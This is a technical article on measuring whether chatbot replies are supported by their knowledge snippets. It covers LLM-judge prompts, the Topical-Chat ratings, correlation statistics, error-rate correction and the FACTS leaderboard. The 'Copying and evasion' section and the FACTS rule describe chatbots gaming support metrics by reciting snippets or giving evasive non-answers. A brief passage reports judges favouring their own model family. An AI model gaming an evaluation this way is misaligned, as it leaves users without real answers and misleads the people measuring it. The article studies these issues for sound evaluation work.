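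Numerical scales make this worse because the prompt seldom explains the difference between a 3 and a 4. One remedy is to ask yes/no questions. Another is to revise the prompt based on the judge's mistakes. BinEval used disagreements with Claude Sonnet 4 on individual questions to rewrite the prompt of a weaker judge, gpt-oss-120b. The weaker judge's result on factual consistency improved by 0.136, according to NotesByLex. The same procedure didn't help with relevance, which is hard to break into separate questions.

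Running the judge several times also reduces random variation, but the results depend on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose a judge catches 60 percent of unsupported replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones, and that its runs are independent. If one flag in three runs is enough to mark a reply as unsupported, the judge catches 94 percent and wrongly flags 27 percent. If two flags are needed, it catches 65 percent and wrongly flags 3 percent. Real runs of the same judge tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the changes would be smaller.

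#### Disagreement between judge models

Models can apply the same prompt very differently. With the claim-splitting prompt in Zhang's study, Opus 4.6 recognised 55.5 percent of the half-complete answers as partial, compared with 16 percent for GPT-4.1 and 12.5 percent for Gemini Flash Lite. When the models were instructed to check each part of the reference, the figures rose to 95, 87 and 74.5 percent. They had disagreed largely because the first prompt had no instruction about completeness.

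In the CheckEval study, Lee, Kim and colleagues also found that more specific questions helped. They tested 12 judge models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, and checklists raised the average agreement between the models by 0.45 compared with rating scales. A reply on which judges disagree is a good one for a person to read, though judges, like human raters, can also agree and be wrong.

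#### Favouring its own family

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored news summaries by GPT-3.5 higher on average than those by freelance writers, even when human judges had preferred the freelance writers' summaries. This could be a bias toward text from its own model family or toward machine-written text in general. The human judges also agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07.

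*IQA-EVAL* (2024), which used language models to evaluate question-answering conversations, tried two ways to reduce the bias. Telling the judge to be impartial hardly changed its scores. The researchers also averaged the scores of several judge models, and concluded that the bias had a limited effect on their overall results.

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither specifically tested judgments of support. A developer can test for the bias by having people label replies from several chatbots as supported or unsupported, then comparing how often the judge accepts unsupported replies from each one. If it accepts them more often from its own model family, the simplest solution is to use a judge from another company.

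### Judging a whole conversation

Some recent judges read a whole conversation and accept parts of it as evidence. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test voice agents that handle phone calls about flights, staff benefits and IT problems. The judge checks whether the agent stayed faithful to its instructions, the company's policies, the results of its database searches and what the caller said. For example, if a caller gives a confirmation code, the agent can repeat it without a supporting document.

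The evidence also depends on what the agent received. In some systems, separate software transcribes the caller's speech before the language model reads it. The judge then checks the model's replies against the transcript, so a name the software transcribed wrongly doesn't count as the model's invention. If a system processes audio directly, its task includes recognizing the name correctly, so the judge compares its replies with what the caller meant to say.

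The researchers defined the rating scale, wrote the prompt and built a development set from synthetic examples. Several models labelled these examples, and people settled the disagreements. The researchers then revised the prompt to address the judge's errors and chose the judge model with the highest accuracy and macro-F1.

Bogavelli and colleagues compared the judge's faithfulness ratings with those of linguists, using a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.836 between the judge and the linguists, and 0.740 between the linguists themselves. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. They also note that if two linguists disagree and the judge agrees with one of them, the judge's kappa rises relative to theirs.

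A judge that sees the whole conversation can catch an agent that quotes one fee early in the call and a different one later. But a single rating for the whole conversation doesn't show which turn went wrong, and a longer call gives the agent more chances to fail. A judge for open-ended chat could read the whole conversation and still label each reply separately against the snippet for that turn.

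Fan and colleagues also judged long conversations, but without a fixed snippet. Their judge searches the web for the sources a model cites, fetches more evidence if necessary, and then checks the claims. Its verdicts therefore depend on both whether the search finds the right page and how the judge reads it.

In EVA-Bench, agents often completed the caller's task without staying faithful. A system built on Gemini 3 Flash left the database in exactly the right state in 74 percent of trials, but its average faithfulness was only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. One built on GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks (61 percent) but had the highest faithfulness of the 12 systems, at 0.75. An agent can book the right flight and still misstate the fee, and a test that checks only the booking would miss that error.

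## Testing a checker on the Topical-Chat ratings

Researchers who propose a checker for dialogue often test it on the same 360 replies to Topical-Chat conversations. A few dialogue researchers rated these replies in 2020, recording whether each one uses a fact. Many later papers call these ratings "groundedness", so readers can easily mistake a good result for evidence that a checker detects unsupported claims.

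### The ratings

In 2019, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had people rate the use of knowledge from 0 to 3, and the raters' agreement was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.62). Mehri and Eskenazi replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question in 2020, when they needed human ratings to test their metric, USR.

The ratings cover replies at 60 randomly chosen points in Topical-Chat's test conversations. Each point has a fact, chosen for its similarity to the original reply, and six replies: the original, one that a person wrote for the study, and four from a small Transformer model trained on the corpus. These four differ only in decoding. One was generated by taking the most likely word at every step, and the others by nucleus sampling with cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

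Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, and five of them worked on Topical-Chat. In a trial round, each rated 30 replies, and the group then discussed the results and revised the instructions. In the main round, three raters scored each reply on six qualities. For "Uses Knowledge", they could give only 0 (no mention of the fact) or 1 (good use of it), so they had to choose one of these scores even when a reply used the fact badly.

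The table shows the average ratings for three of the six qualities.

| Source of the reply | Uses knowledge (0–1) | Understandable (0–1) | Overall quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written by a person | 0.96 | 0.99 | 4.80 |
| Original reply | 0.72 | 0.95 | 4.25 |
| Model, likeliest word | 0.47 | 0.60 | 2.76 |
| Model, nucleus sampling at 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| Model, nucleus sampling at 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 2.39 |
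| Model, nucleus sampling at 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 2.29 |

The new human replies scored higher than the originals on every quality, probably because their writers knew how raters would judge them. The original speakers were trying to keep a whole conversation going and did not know which fact the formula would later attach to their message.

The model's replies were poor even for 2020, and raters couldn't understand about half of them. The rater guide's examples of incomprehensible replies include one that calls *Inception* "the first racing movie to be a woman".

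### How the rating got its new name

*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) already called these ratings "groundedness". It defined the term as how well the response refers to the knowledge it was given, which is still about whether the response uses that knowledge.

The name "groundedness" became common after Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced a checker called UniEval in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*. They say in a footnote that they rephrased the names of the original qualities, and "uses knowledge" became "groundedness". Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, cite UniEval for their list of qualities and describe groundedness as whether the response "is grounded on the provided knowledge". A reader who hadn't seen the 2020 instructions could easily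 think this meant whether the knowledge snippet supports the response.

UniEval is a version of the language model T5 that answers yes-or-no questions. For this rating, the question is "Does this response use knowledge from the fact?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

UniEval's training examples also teach it to check whether a reply uses the knowledge snippet. Zhong and colleagues made good examples by using software to paraphrase a sentence from a conversation's knowledge, and bad ones by taking a sentence from a different conversation's knowledge. UniEval therefore learned to tell related sentences from unrelated ones, but these examples gave it no reason to reject a related sentence with the wrong date.

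The same paper tests support only for summaries. To teach UniEval "consistency", the researchers altered correct summaries by changing numbers, swapping names and replacing words with their opposites. They could have altered dialogue replies in the same way, but the human ratings they wanted to match didn't measure whether replies were supported.

### Where use and support diverge

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses two definitions of groundedness for the same Topical-Chat ratings. The basic prompt asks judges whether the response uses the fact. A more detailed prompt also tells them to lower the score for unsupported claims and contradictions. The study used the detailed prompt to test whether longer instructions make judges more consistent.

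The table applies both definitions to the Space Jam replies. Reply I is an added example that uses the snippet correctly and then states something invented.

| Reply | Uses the fact | Uses the fact and adds nothing unsupported | Supported by the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B: "Space Jam was released in 1986" | 0 or 1 | 0 | No, contradicted |
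| C: "Michael Jordan plays himself in Space Jam" | 0 | 0 | No, unverifiable |
| D: "I loved it as a kid" | 0 | 0 | No, unverifiable (?) |
| E: "That's interesting, tell me more" | 0 | 0 | Asserts nothing |
| I: "Space Jam is the highest-grossing basketball film, and it won an Oscar" | 1 | 0 | No, unverifiable |

Reply I gets full marks for using the fact, even though its Oscar is invented. Reply E gets 0, the same as reply C, although it can't mislead anyone. The detailed prompt corrects the score for I but still gives E a low score because E doesn't use the fact.

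In the 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues, 42 percent of the human-written Topical-Chat replies that contained something their snippet supported also contained something it didn't. The audit's labels also give an estimate of how well a perfect support checker would do if tested on whether replies use their snippets. Its verdicts would have a correlation of only 0.37 with perfect verdicts on use if generic replies counted as supported, and 0.67 if they counted as unsupported. Both correlations would probably be lower with the 2020 ratings, because those raters were more generous about use, finding it in 72 percent of the original replies.

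The judges in the 2026 study may not have been able to apply either definition. The printed prompts refer to "the fact that this response is conditioned on" but have slots only for the conversation and the response. Unless the researchers included the fact in the conversation, the judges had to guess whether the response used it.

### The published correlations

The checkers that researchers have tested on these ratings work in very different ways.

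- **METEOR** compares the words of a reply with those of the original human reply, allowing for synonyms. It doesn't read the fact.
- **USR** combines several scores from a language model called RoBERTa. One part estimates how likely each word of the reply is. Another, the retrieval part, learned to tell the true next reply from a random one, and one version of it sees only the fact and the reply. A regression then combines the parts into a score for overall quality.
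- **CTC**, the metric by Deng and colleagues, estimates how far the knowledge supports each word of the reply, and adds up the results.
- **ChatGPT**, in the study by Chiang and Lee, gave each reply 20 ratings, which they averaged. They compared several ways of asking for the rating, including the one used in G-Eval.
- **Seven newer judges**, including GPT-4o, rated the replies in the 2026 study.

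The table gives their correlations with the human ratings of use. The years are those of the studies that reported the figures.

| Checker | Year | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 2021 | 0.262 | 0.268 |
| METEOR | 2020 | 0.333 | 0.391 |
| USR, overall score | 2020 | 0.318 | 0.335 |
| USR, retrieval part with the fact only | 2020 | 0.222 | 0.447 |
| CTC, best version | 2021 | 0.524 | 0.477 |
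| UniEval | 2022 | 0.536 | 0.575 |
| ChatGPT, G-Eval's method | 2023 | 0.311 | – |
| ChatGPT, free answer | 2023 | 0.563 | – |
| ChatGPT, analysis before the rating | 2023 | 0.725 | – |
| Qwen3-30B, lowest of seven judges | 2026 | 0.40 | – |
| GPT-4o, highest of seven judges | 2026 | 0.54 | – |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight-line relationship, while Spearman's depends only on their order. UniEval is well ahead of CTC on Spearman's, but the two are almost level on Pearson's. The retrieval part of USR scores twice as high on Spearman's as on Pearson's. Comparing one paper's Spearman figure with another's Pearson figure can therefore suggest a difference between checkers that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

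Chiang and Lee report Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, instead of Spearman's. Their tau values for Topical-Chat are hard to rely on. The values for two different prompts match on all four qualities, even though the prompts' Pearson correlations differ, so one row may be a copying error.

The figures also cover different replies. Mehri and Eskenazi tested METEOR and USR on 300 replies, leaving out the originals because METEOR would have compared each one with itself. Deng and colleagues tested their own metrics on all 360 replies, but reprinted the older figures beside their own results.

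#### Why the same model can get very different results

ChatGPT's correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.725 depending on how Chiang and Lee asked for the rating. G-Eval's method, with only a number allowed as output, gave the lowest correlation. Dropping G-Eval's evaluation steps raised it to 0.358. Letting the model answer freely raised it to 0.563, even though most of its answers were still just a number. Asking for an analysis before the rating gave the highest correlation.

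This range is wider than the gap between METEOR and UniEval, so a figure for "ChatGPT" is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and newer models' results may depend less on the output format.

Small design choices also affected the trained checkers' scores. Deng and colleagues tried six versions of CTC, whose Spearman correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.48. Zhong and colleagues compared UniEval with the best of these. UniEval scored 0.575 when it learned the qualities one after another, but 0.456 when it learned them all at once. If researchers use the test ratings to choose between versions, the chosen version's score will tend to be too high, because some of its lead is luck.

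### How precise the figures are

Even without such selection, 360 replies don't pin down a correlation very precisely. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval starts by converting the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of replies. UniEval's correlation of 0.575 gives a z of 0.655. If the figure covers all 360 replies, the 95 percent margin of error on z is 1.96/√357, or 0.104, so z ranges from 0.551 to 0.759. Converting these limits back to correlations gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.50 to 0.64.

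The true interval is wider because the replies aren't independent. Each group of six replies shares a conversation and a fact, and some facts are easier to recognise in a reply than others. If this halved the effective number of replies to 180, the interval would be 0.47 to 0.67. In the worst case, with 60 independent observations, it would be 0.38 to 0.72. Researchers with the individual scores could measure the effect by repeatedly resampling whole conversations.

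The simple calculation gives CTC's Spearman correlation of 0.477 an interval of 0.39 to 0.55, which overlaps with UniEval's. A paired test could still find a difference between the two, because they scored the same replies and some of the sampling error affects both alike. Chiang and Lee used a paired test, Williams's test, to compare their prompts.

#### The ceiling

The ratings contain errors too, so even a perfect checker wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. The average correlation between two raters on "Uses Knowledge" was 0.709. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the mean of k raters from the correlation r between pairs:

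reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three raters, this gives 3 × 0.709 / (1 + 2 × 0.709) = 0.88. A perfect measure of use could be expected to reach a correlation of at most the square root of 0.88, or about 0.94.

Ties lower the limit for Spearman's correlation somewhat. The mean of three yes-or-no ratings can take only four values, so many replies share a rank, and a checker that gives every reply a different score can't match those ranks exactly.

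Disagreement between raters therefore doesn't explain why UniEval scored only 0.575. However, the ceiling applies to a checker that measures whether a reply uses the snippet. A checker that perfectly measured whether the snippet supports the reply could score far below the ceiling, because a reply can use a snippet without being supported by it.

### Scoring well without reading the fact

A checker can get a respectable correlation on this test without comparing the reply with the fact. METEOR does so, partly because the formula selected each fact for its similarity to the original reply, so a reply that resembles the original is likely to resemble the fact too.

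The mix of replies also raises a checker's correlation with the ratings. A third of the replies come from people and average 0.84 for knowledge use, while the rest come from one weak model and average 0.40. Suppose a program could only tell these two groups apart, and gave every human reply one score and every model reply a lower one. The difference between the groups accounts for a variance of ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.44² = 0.043. The total variance of the averaged ratings is about 0.20, judging from the overall mean and the agreement between raters. The program's Pearson correlation would therefore be √(0.043/0.20), or about 0.46.

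That is higher than METEOR or either version of USR, and not far below UniEval's 0.536. It may also explain how GPT-4o could reach 0.54 even if it wasn't shown the fact, because people's replies were more fluent and more informative, and a judge could have used those qualities as clues.

Other results fit this explanation. A version of UniEval trained only to detect engaging replies had a Spearman correlation of 0.431 with the ratings of use. CTC's measure of engagingness, which also takes the conversation as input, had a correlation of 0.404.

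The problem is worse when researchers average the ratings by source and compare the averages. The six sources are two kinds of human reply and four settings of one model, so a checker mostly has to distinguish human replies from the model's. Deng and colleagues found that length alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.986 with these averaged ratings, higher than the 0.967 for their best metric. USR's Spearman correlation of 1.0 is also unimpressive, since it had only five sources to rank.

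One remedy is to calculate the correlation on the model's replies alone, which would remove the advantage of recognising human writing. Another is to give the checker the wrong fact. If its scores stay much the same, it isn't using the fact.

#### A different corpus gives a different ranking

Mehri and Eskenazi also collected ratings for PersonaChat, a corpus in which speakers have a few sentences about an invented personality instead of facts. The version of USR's retrieval part that did best on Topical-Chat had a Spearman correlation of 0.447 with the ratings on that corpus, but −0.09 on PersonaChat. The version that also takes the conversation as input reached 0.631 on PersonaChat. The correlation for CTC's best version was 0.477 on Topical-Chat and 0.711 on PersonaChat.

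The two sets used the same questions and similar numbers of replies, so a checker's result on Topical-Chat is weak evidence even of how well it detects use of the knowledge snippet on other data.

### What to use to test support

A high correlation on the Topical-Chat ratings still suggests that a checker can detect when a chatbot ignores its snippet, especially if the correlation holds for the model's replies alone. A developer might want to check for this after changing the search component or the prompt.

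A good result on the Topical-Chat ratings isn't evidence that the checker can catch a wrong date or an invented detail. For example, Deng and colleagues' CTC metric scores summaries by averaging the support for each word, so unsupported words lower the score. For dialogue, it sums the support instead, on the grounds that a chatbot is allowed to create new information. Inventing an Oscar for Space Jam therefore can't lower a reply's score, and may raise it slightly if any of the added words match the snippet.

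Q², by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.46 with the Topical-Chat ratings, although it beat the overlap and NLI checks on labels of support. Someone who chose a checker from the Topical-Chat results would pick UniEval over Q² without having tested whether either can tell if a reply is supported.

BEGIN is a better choice for that question because its labels record whether the snippet supports the reply. It includes replies from models trained on Topical-Chat, so researchers can keep the same kind of conversation. They should report results for those replies separately because their snippets are longer. But BEGIN's models are also old, and its labels don't separate contradictions from additions.

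Another option is to label the 360 replies again for support. At the speed the AIS annotators reached by the end of their study, one person could finish in a little over seven hours. Each reply would then have both a rating for use and a label for support, which would show how often the two differ and which one a checker's scores match more closely. The model's replies would still be dated, so a developer would also need labelled replies from the chatbot they plan to check.

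## From verdicts to a reported error rate

A developer who has human labels for some of a chatbot's replies can use a judge to estimate how often the chatbot makes claims its snippets don't support. The share of replies the judge flags is a poor estimate on its own, because the judge misses some unsupported replies and flags some supported ones.

In an invented example, a judge flags 180 of 1,000 replies as unsupported. On a human-labelled sample, it flags 80 percent of the unsupported replies and passes 92 percent of the supported ones.

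### Choosing a threshold

If a checker gives a score, the developer has to choose a threshold for flagging replies. Suppose the judge returns the probability that a reply is unsupported, and the developer tries three thresholds on the labelled sample. The table shows the results each threshold would give for 1,000 replies, of which 139 are unsupported (the next part derives that number).

| Flag replies above | Unsupported replies caught | Other replies passed | Errors missed | False alarms |
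|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 80% | 11 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 92% | 28 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 98% | 63 | 17 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 17 more errors and adds 103 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true for a chatbot that explains patient leaflets, where a missed error could be a wrong dose and a false alarm takes a minute of a pharmacist's time. For a chatbot that talks about films, 0.8 may be a better threshold, because a wrong release year does little harm and blocking good replies makes the conversation worse.

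If the judge's probabilities are calibrated, so that about 30 percent of replies scored 0.3 really are unsupported, the costs determine the threshold directly. Passing a reply with probability p has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Many judges aren't calibrated, so counting the mistakes on the labelled sample, as in the table, is safer.

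Changing the prompt can have the same effect as moving the threshold. When Cheng and colleagues switched GPT-5 to a newer judge prompt for the FACTS leaderboard, it caught 46 of 68 ungrounded responses instead of 19, but also rejected 69 of 252 grounded ones instead of 18. The new prompt is better only if one considers a miss at least 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and measure the judge's accuracy on another, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the accuracy figures.

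### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let θ be the true share of unsupported replies. The judge flags 80 percent of those, plus 8 percent of the rest:

0.18 = 0.80θ + 0.08(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.18 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.72 = 0.139

So about 139 replies are unsupported, although the judge flagged 180. It caught 111 of the 139, missed 28, and wrongly flagged 69 of the other 861. This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The 80 percent is the judge's sensitivity and the 92 percent is its specificity.

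Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. This judge overstates error rates below 28.6 percent and understates higher ones. It also understates differences between chatbots, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.2.

The formula works only if the judge flags unsupported replies more often than supported ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. Even then, it can give a negative error rate. If the judge had flagged 5 percent of replies, less than its supposed false alarm rate of 8 percent, the corrected rate would be −4 percent. The developer could report zero, but should first suspect that the 8 percent is wrong for these replies.

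A judge that flags nothing is harder to deal with. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, the judge flagged nothing in the main batch, and its recall in the study was only about 0.2. The paper concludes that a flag rate of zero can't put a limit on the true error rate, and that only independent human labels can. It also warns that recall was measured over patterns of error and the flag rate over turns, so combining them gives only a rough idea of the undercount. For the same reason, a judge's accuracy on single claims can't be used to correct a flag rate for whole replies.

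### The margin of error

The simplest margin of error for the 180 flags is 2.4 percentage points either way, but this is for the flag rate. Dividing by 0.72 to correct for the judge's mistakes raises it to 3.3 points, even if the two accuracy figures are exactly right. They aren't, because they come from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty from all three sources:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

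Here f is the share flagged among n replies, s is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ unsupported replies, and c is the specificity, measured on m₀ supported ones. With 100 labelled replies of each kind, the margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 7.3 points. The corrected rate is 13.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 21 percent. The small-sample refinement that Lee and colleagues recommend gives 5 to 21 percent. Judging more replies would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. A small error in the specificity affects the result a lot because it applies to the 86 percent of replies that are supported.

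This also means the best threshold for blocking replies may not be the best one for measuring an error rate. At a threshold of 0.8, the judge misses nearly half the errors, but the margin is only 6.2 points, compared with 10.2 at 0.3 with the same 100 labels of each kind. The correction can make up for missed errors if the developer knows how many the judge misses.

The formula treats replies as independent, but a chatbot that misunderstands a user once may repeat the mistake for several turns. Resampling whole conversations accounts for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar method for reviews of scientific papers, resampling papers instead of conversations. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the rate of similar pairs,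 drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from their sampling distributions, and used those values to correct the rate. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

People have to label replies to measure the judge's accuracy, and those labels can also be used to estimate the error rate directly. Suppose they label 200 further replies, drawn at random from the same conversations as the 1,000. If the true error rate is 13.9 percent, an estimate from the human labels alone would have a margin of 4.8 points. Using the labels only to correct the judge would give a wider margin of 6.5 points, even with the judge's verdicts on another 1,000 replies.

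Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can read unlimited replies, both must be above about 85 percent when half the replies are unsupported, and above about 91 percent at the rate in this example. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

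A better method is to start from the human estimate and use the judge to adjust it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways of doing this, including PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. Its estimate is

human rate on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's flag rate on the unlabelled replies − judge's flag rate on the labelled replies)

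Suppose people find 30 of the 200 replies unsupported (15 percent), and the judge flags 38 of the same 200 (19 percent). The judge flagged 18 percent of the other 1,000, which suggests that the labelled sample by chance contains slightly more errors than the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 15 + 0.5 × (18 − 19) = 14.5 percent.

The weight λ determines how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. At λ = 0 the method ignores the verdicts, and at λ = 1 it becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI). Chen and colleagues give a formula for the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, and here that λ is about 0.5. The table compares the methods for a true error rate of 13.9 percent.

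| Method | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Judge corrected with 200 human labels | ±6.5 |
| PPI | ±4.9 |
| 200 human labels alone | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 |

To reach a margin of 3.9 points without a judge, people would have to label about 308 replies, so the judge saves about 108 labels. Even if the judge checked an unlimited number of replies, the margin would only fall to about 3.7 points, so a more accurate judge would help more than additional replies.

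#### When the labels come from somewhere else

PPI++ requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of the replies being measured. In a test set that a developer collects to study the judge's mistakes, half the replies may be unsupported. The judge would flag 44 percent of such a set, and ordinary PPI would estimate the chatbot's error rate as 50 + (18 − 44) = 24 percent, far above the true 13.9. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 13.9, because all it takes from the test set is the judge's accuracy on supported and on unsupported replies, not the proportion of each. This is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it.

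However, the correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both sets of replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when the replies come from different models. Two judges checked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. Fiedler measured each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using one set of accuracy figures for both models produced a confident result that ranked the better model as worse.

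The same could happen to a developer who updates a chatbot. Suppose the new version paraphrases more, so that the judge passes only 85 percent of its supported replies instead of 92. If the true error rate is still 13.9 percent, the judge will flag 24 percent of replies, and the old correction will give an estimated error rate of 22.3 percent. The developer would think the update had made the chatbot much worse.

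Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model, with intervals, before using one model's figures for another. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that this is safe, because a real difference may not show up in a small sample. A developer who is already labelling replies from each version may as well choose them at random and use PPI++.

None of these methods corrects errors in the human labels. If the raters are too lenient about names, for instance, the corrected error rate will also be too low.

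### What to divide by

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 replies make no checkable claim, like "That's interesting, tell me more". None of the unsupported replies (138.9 before rounding) can be among them, so the error rate among the other 700 is 138.9/700, or 19.8 percent. The rate over all replies, 13.9 percent, indicates how often a user will meet an unsupported reply. The rate over the 700 indicates how far to trust the chatbot when it makes a checkable claim. More small talk would lower the first rate even if the chatbot's claims were no better supported.

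The judge's accuracy must also be measured on the same replies that the denominator counts. Suppose all 180 flags fall on the 700 checkable replies, a flag rate of 25.7 percent. Among these, the judge wrongly flags 69 of the 561 supported replies, so its specificity is 87.7 percent, and the correction gives 19.8 percent again. Using the overall specificity of 92 percent would give 24.6 percent, which is too high because the 92 percent includes generic replies, which this judge classifies more accurately.

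Some judges exclude parts of a reply before the error rate is calculated. The grounding prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for judges, tells the judge to ignore conversational filler, hedges and remarks such as "let me explain". The judge also ignores statements that something is absent from the source, unless the source directly contradicts them. A chatbot that correctly says its snippet doesn't name the director therefore gets no credit, and each of its remaining claims counts for more in the error rate.

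The ranking of two models can depend on whether accuracy is calculated over all questions or only those attempted. On the part of the FACTS leaderboard that tests knowledge without documents, o4-mini answered 20.4 percent of all questions correctly and GPT-5 mini answered 16.0 percent. But GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, and it was right on 49.6 percent of those it attempted, compared with 22.9 percent for o4-mini.

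They can also make a figure sound worse than it is. GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 86 percent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises confident wrong answers. The newsletter writer karozieminski explains that this is the share of the questions it didn't answer correctly for which it made something up instead of declining. The model answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, so it gave wrong answers to about 0.86 × 43, or 37 percent, of all questions.

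### Copying and evasion

If support is the only measure, a chatbot can score perfectly by reciting its snippet at every turn or by always replying "That's interesting", because neither produces an unsupported claim. The "uncooperative" replies in the 2022 audit and the recited snippets in CHARP show that trained models do tend to copy.

Chawla and colleagues scale the scores of real models between those of two imaginary extremes, a system that always outputs the evidence word for word and one that ignores the evidence and just continues the conversation. They also found that adding a second measure isn't enough if both are automatic. Models trained using automatic scores for support and conversational fit did better on those scores than models trained without them, but human judges rated them lower.

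Developers should therefore report at least three rates: how often replies are supported by the snippet, how often they use it, and how often they suit the conversation. Reporting how often a reply passes all three also helps, because separate averages don't show whether the same replies are both supported and responsive. In the running example, 861 replies contain nothing unsupported, but 300 of these assert nothing. The other 561, or 56.1 percent of all replies, tell the user something that the snippet supports, though some of them may not address what the user said.

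#### The FACTS disqualification rule

The grounding part of the FACTS leaderboard combines support and helpfulness in one score. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the response is grounded and whether it sufficiently addresses the request. A response that doesn't address the request is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if everything in it is grounded.

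*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the first version of the benchmark, introduced the rule because short, evasive responses could earn high scores. That version required consensus among the judges so that the rule would filter out only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding.

The FACTS rule keeps ineligible responses in the denominator, so a chatbot that evades requests lowers its score. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 requests, answers 60 well, makes unsupported claims in 10 and evades 30. It would score 90 percent on support alone, 86 percent if the evaluator dropped the evasive answers, and 60 percent under the FACTS rule.

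In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0). By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

These scores aren't corrected for the judges' mistakes. On the 320 human-rated responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83.3 percent of the grounded ones and GPT-5 accepted 72.6 percent. If those rates held on the leaderboard, a model whose every response was grounded and helpful would score only about 78 percent. GPT-5.2, at 76 percent, may therefore be much closer to perfect than its score suggests. Judges can be more accurate on some models' responses than on others', so the rates may not hold, but a score of 76 percent still doesn't mean that a quarter of the responses were ungrounded or unhelpful.

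Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 percent, while the December 2025 results give Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2. The tasks didn't change between versions, so the new judges and prompt probably account for most of the difference.

The rule needs adjusting for open-ended conversation, where users often request nothing and a friendly acknowledgement may be a good reply. It makes sense to disqualify evasive replies only when the user wants information that the snippet contains, and to rate fit separately on other turns. The rule is also less suited to catching copying, because a copied passage can answer a request. Someone who reads the conversation can tell whether the reply answers naturally or just recites the snippet.

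### What a report should state

Besides the rates for use and fit, readers need to know:

- what each label means, and whether one unsupported claim fails the whole reply
- what evidence the raters and the judge saw, including how much of the conversation, and whether users' own statements counted as support
- how the raters and the judge treated opinions, personal stories and generic replies, and how many there were of each
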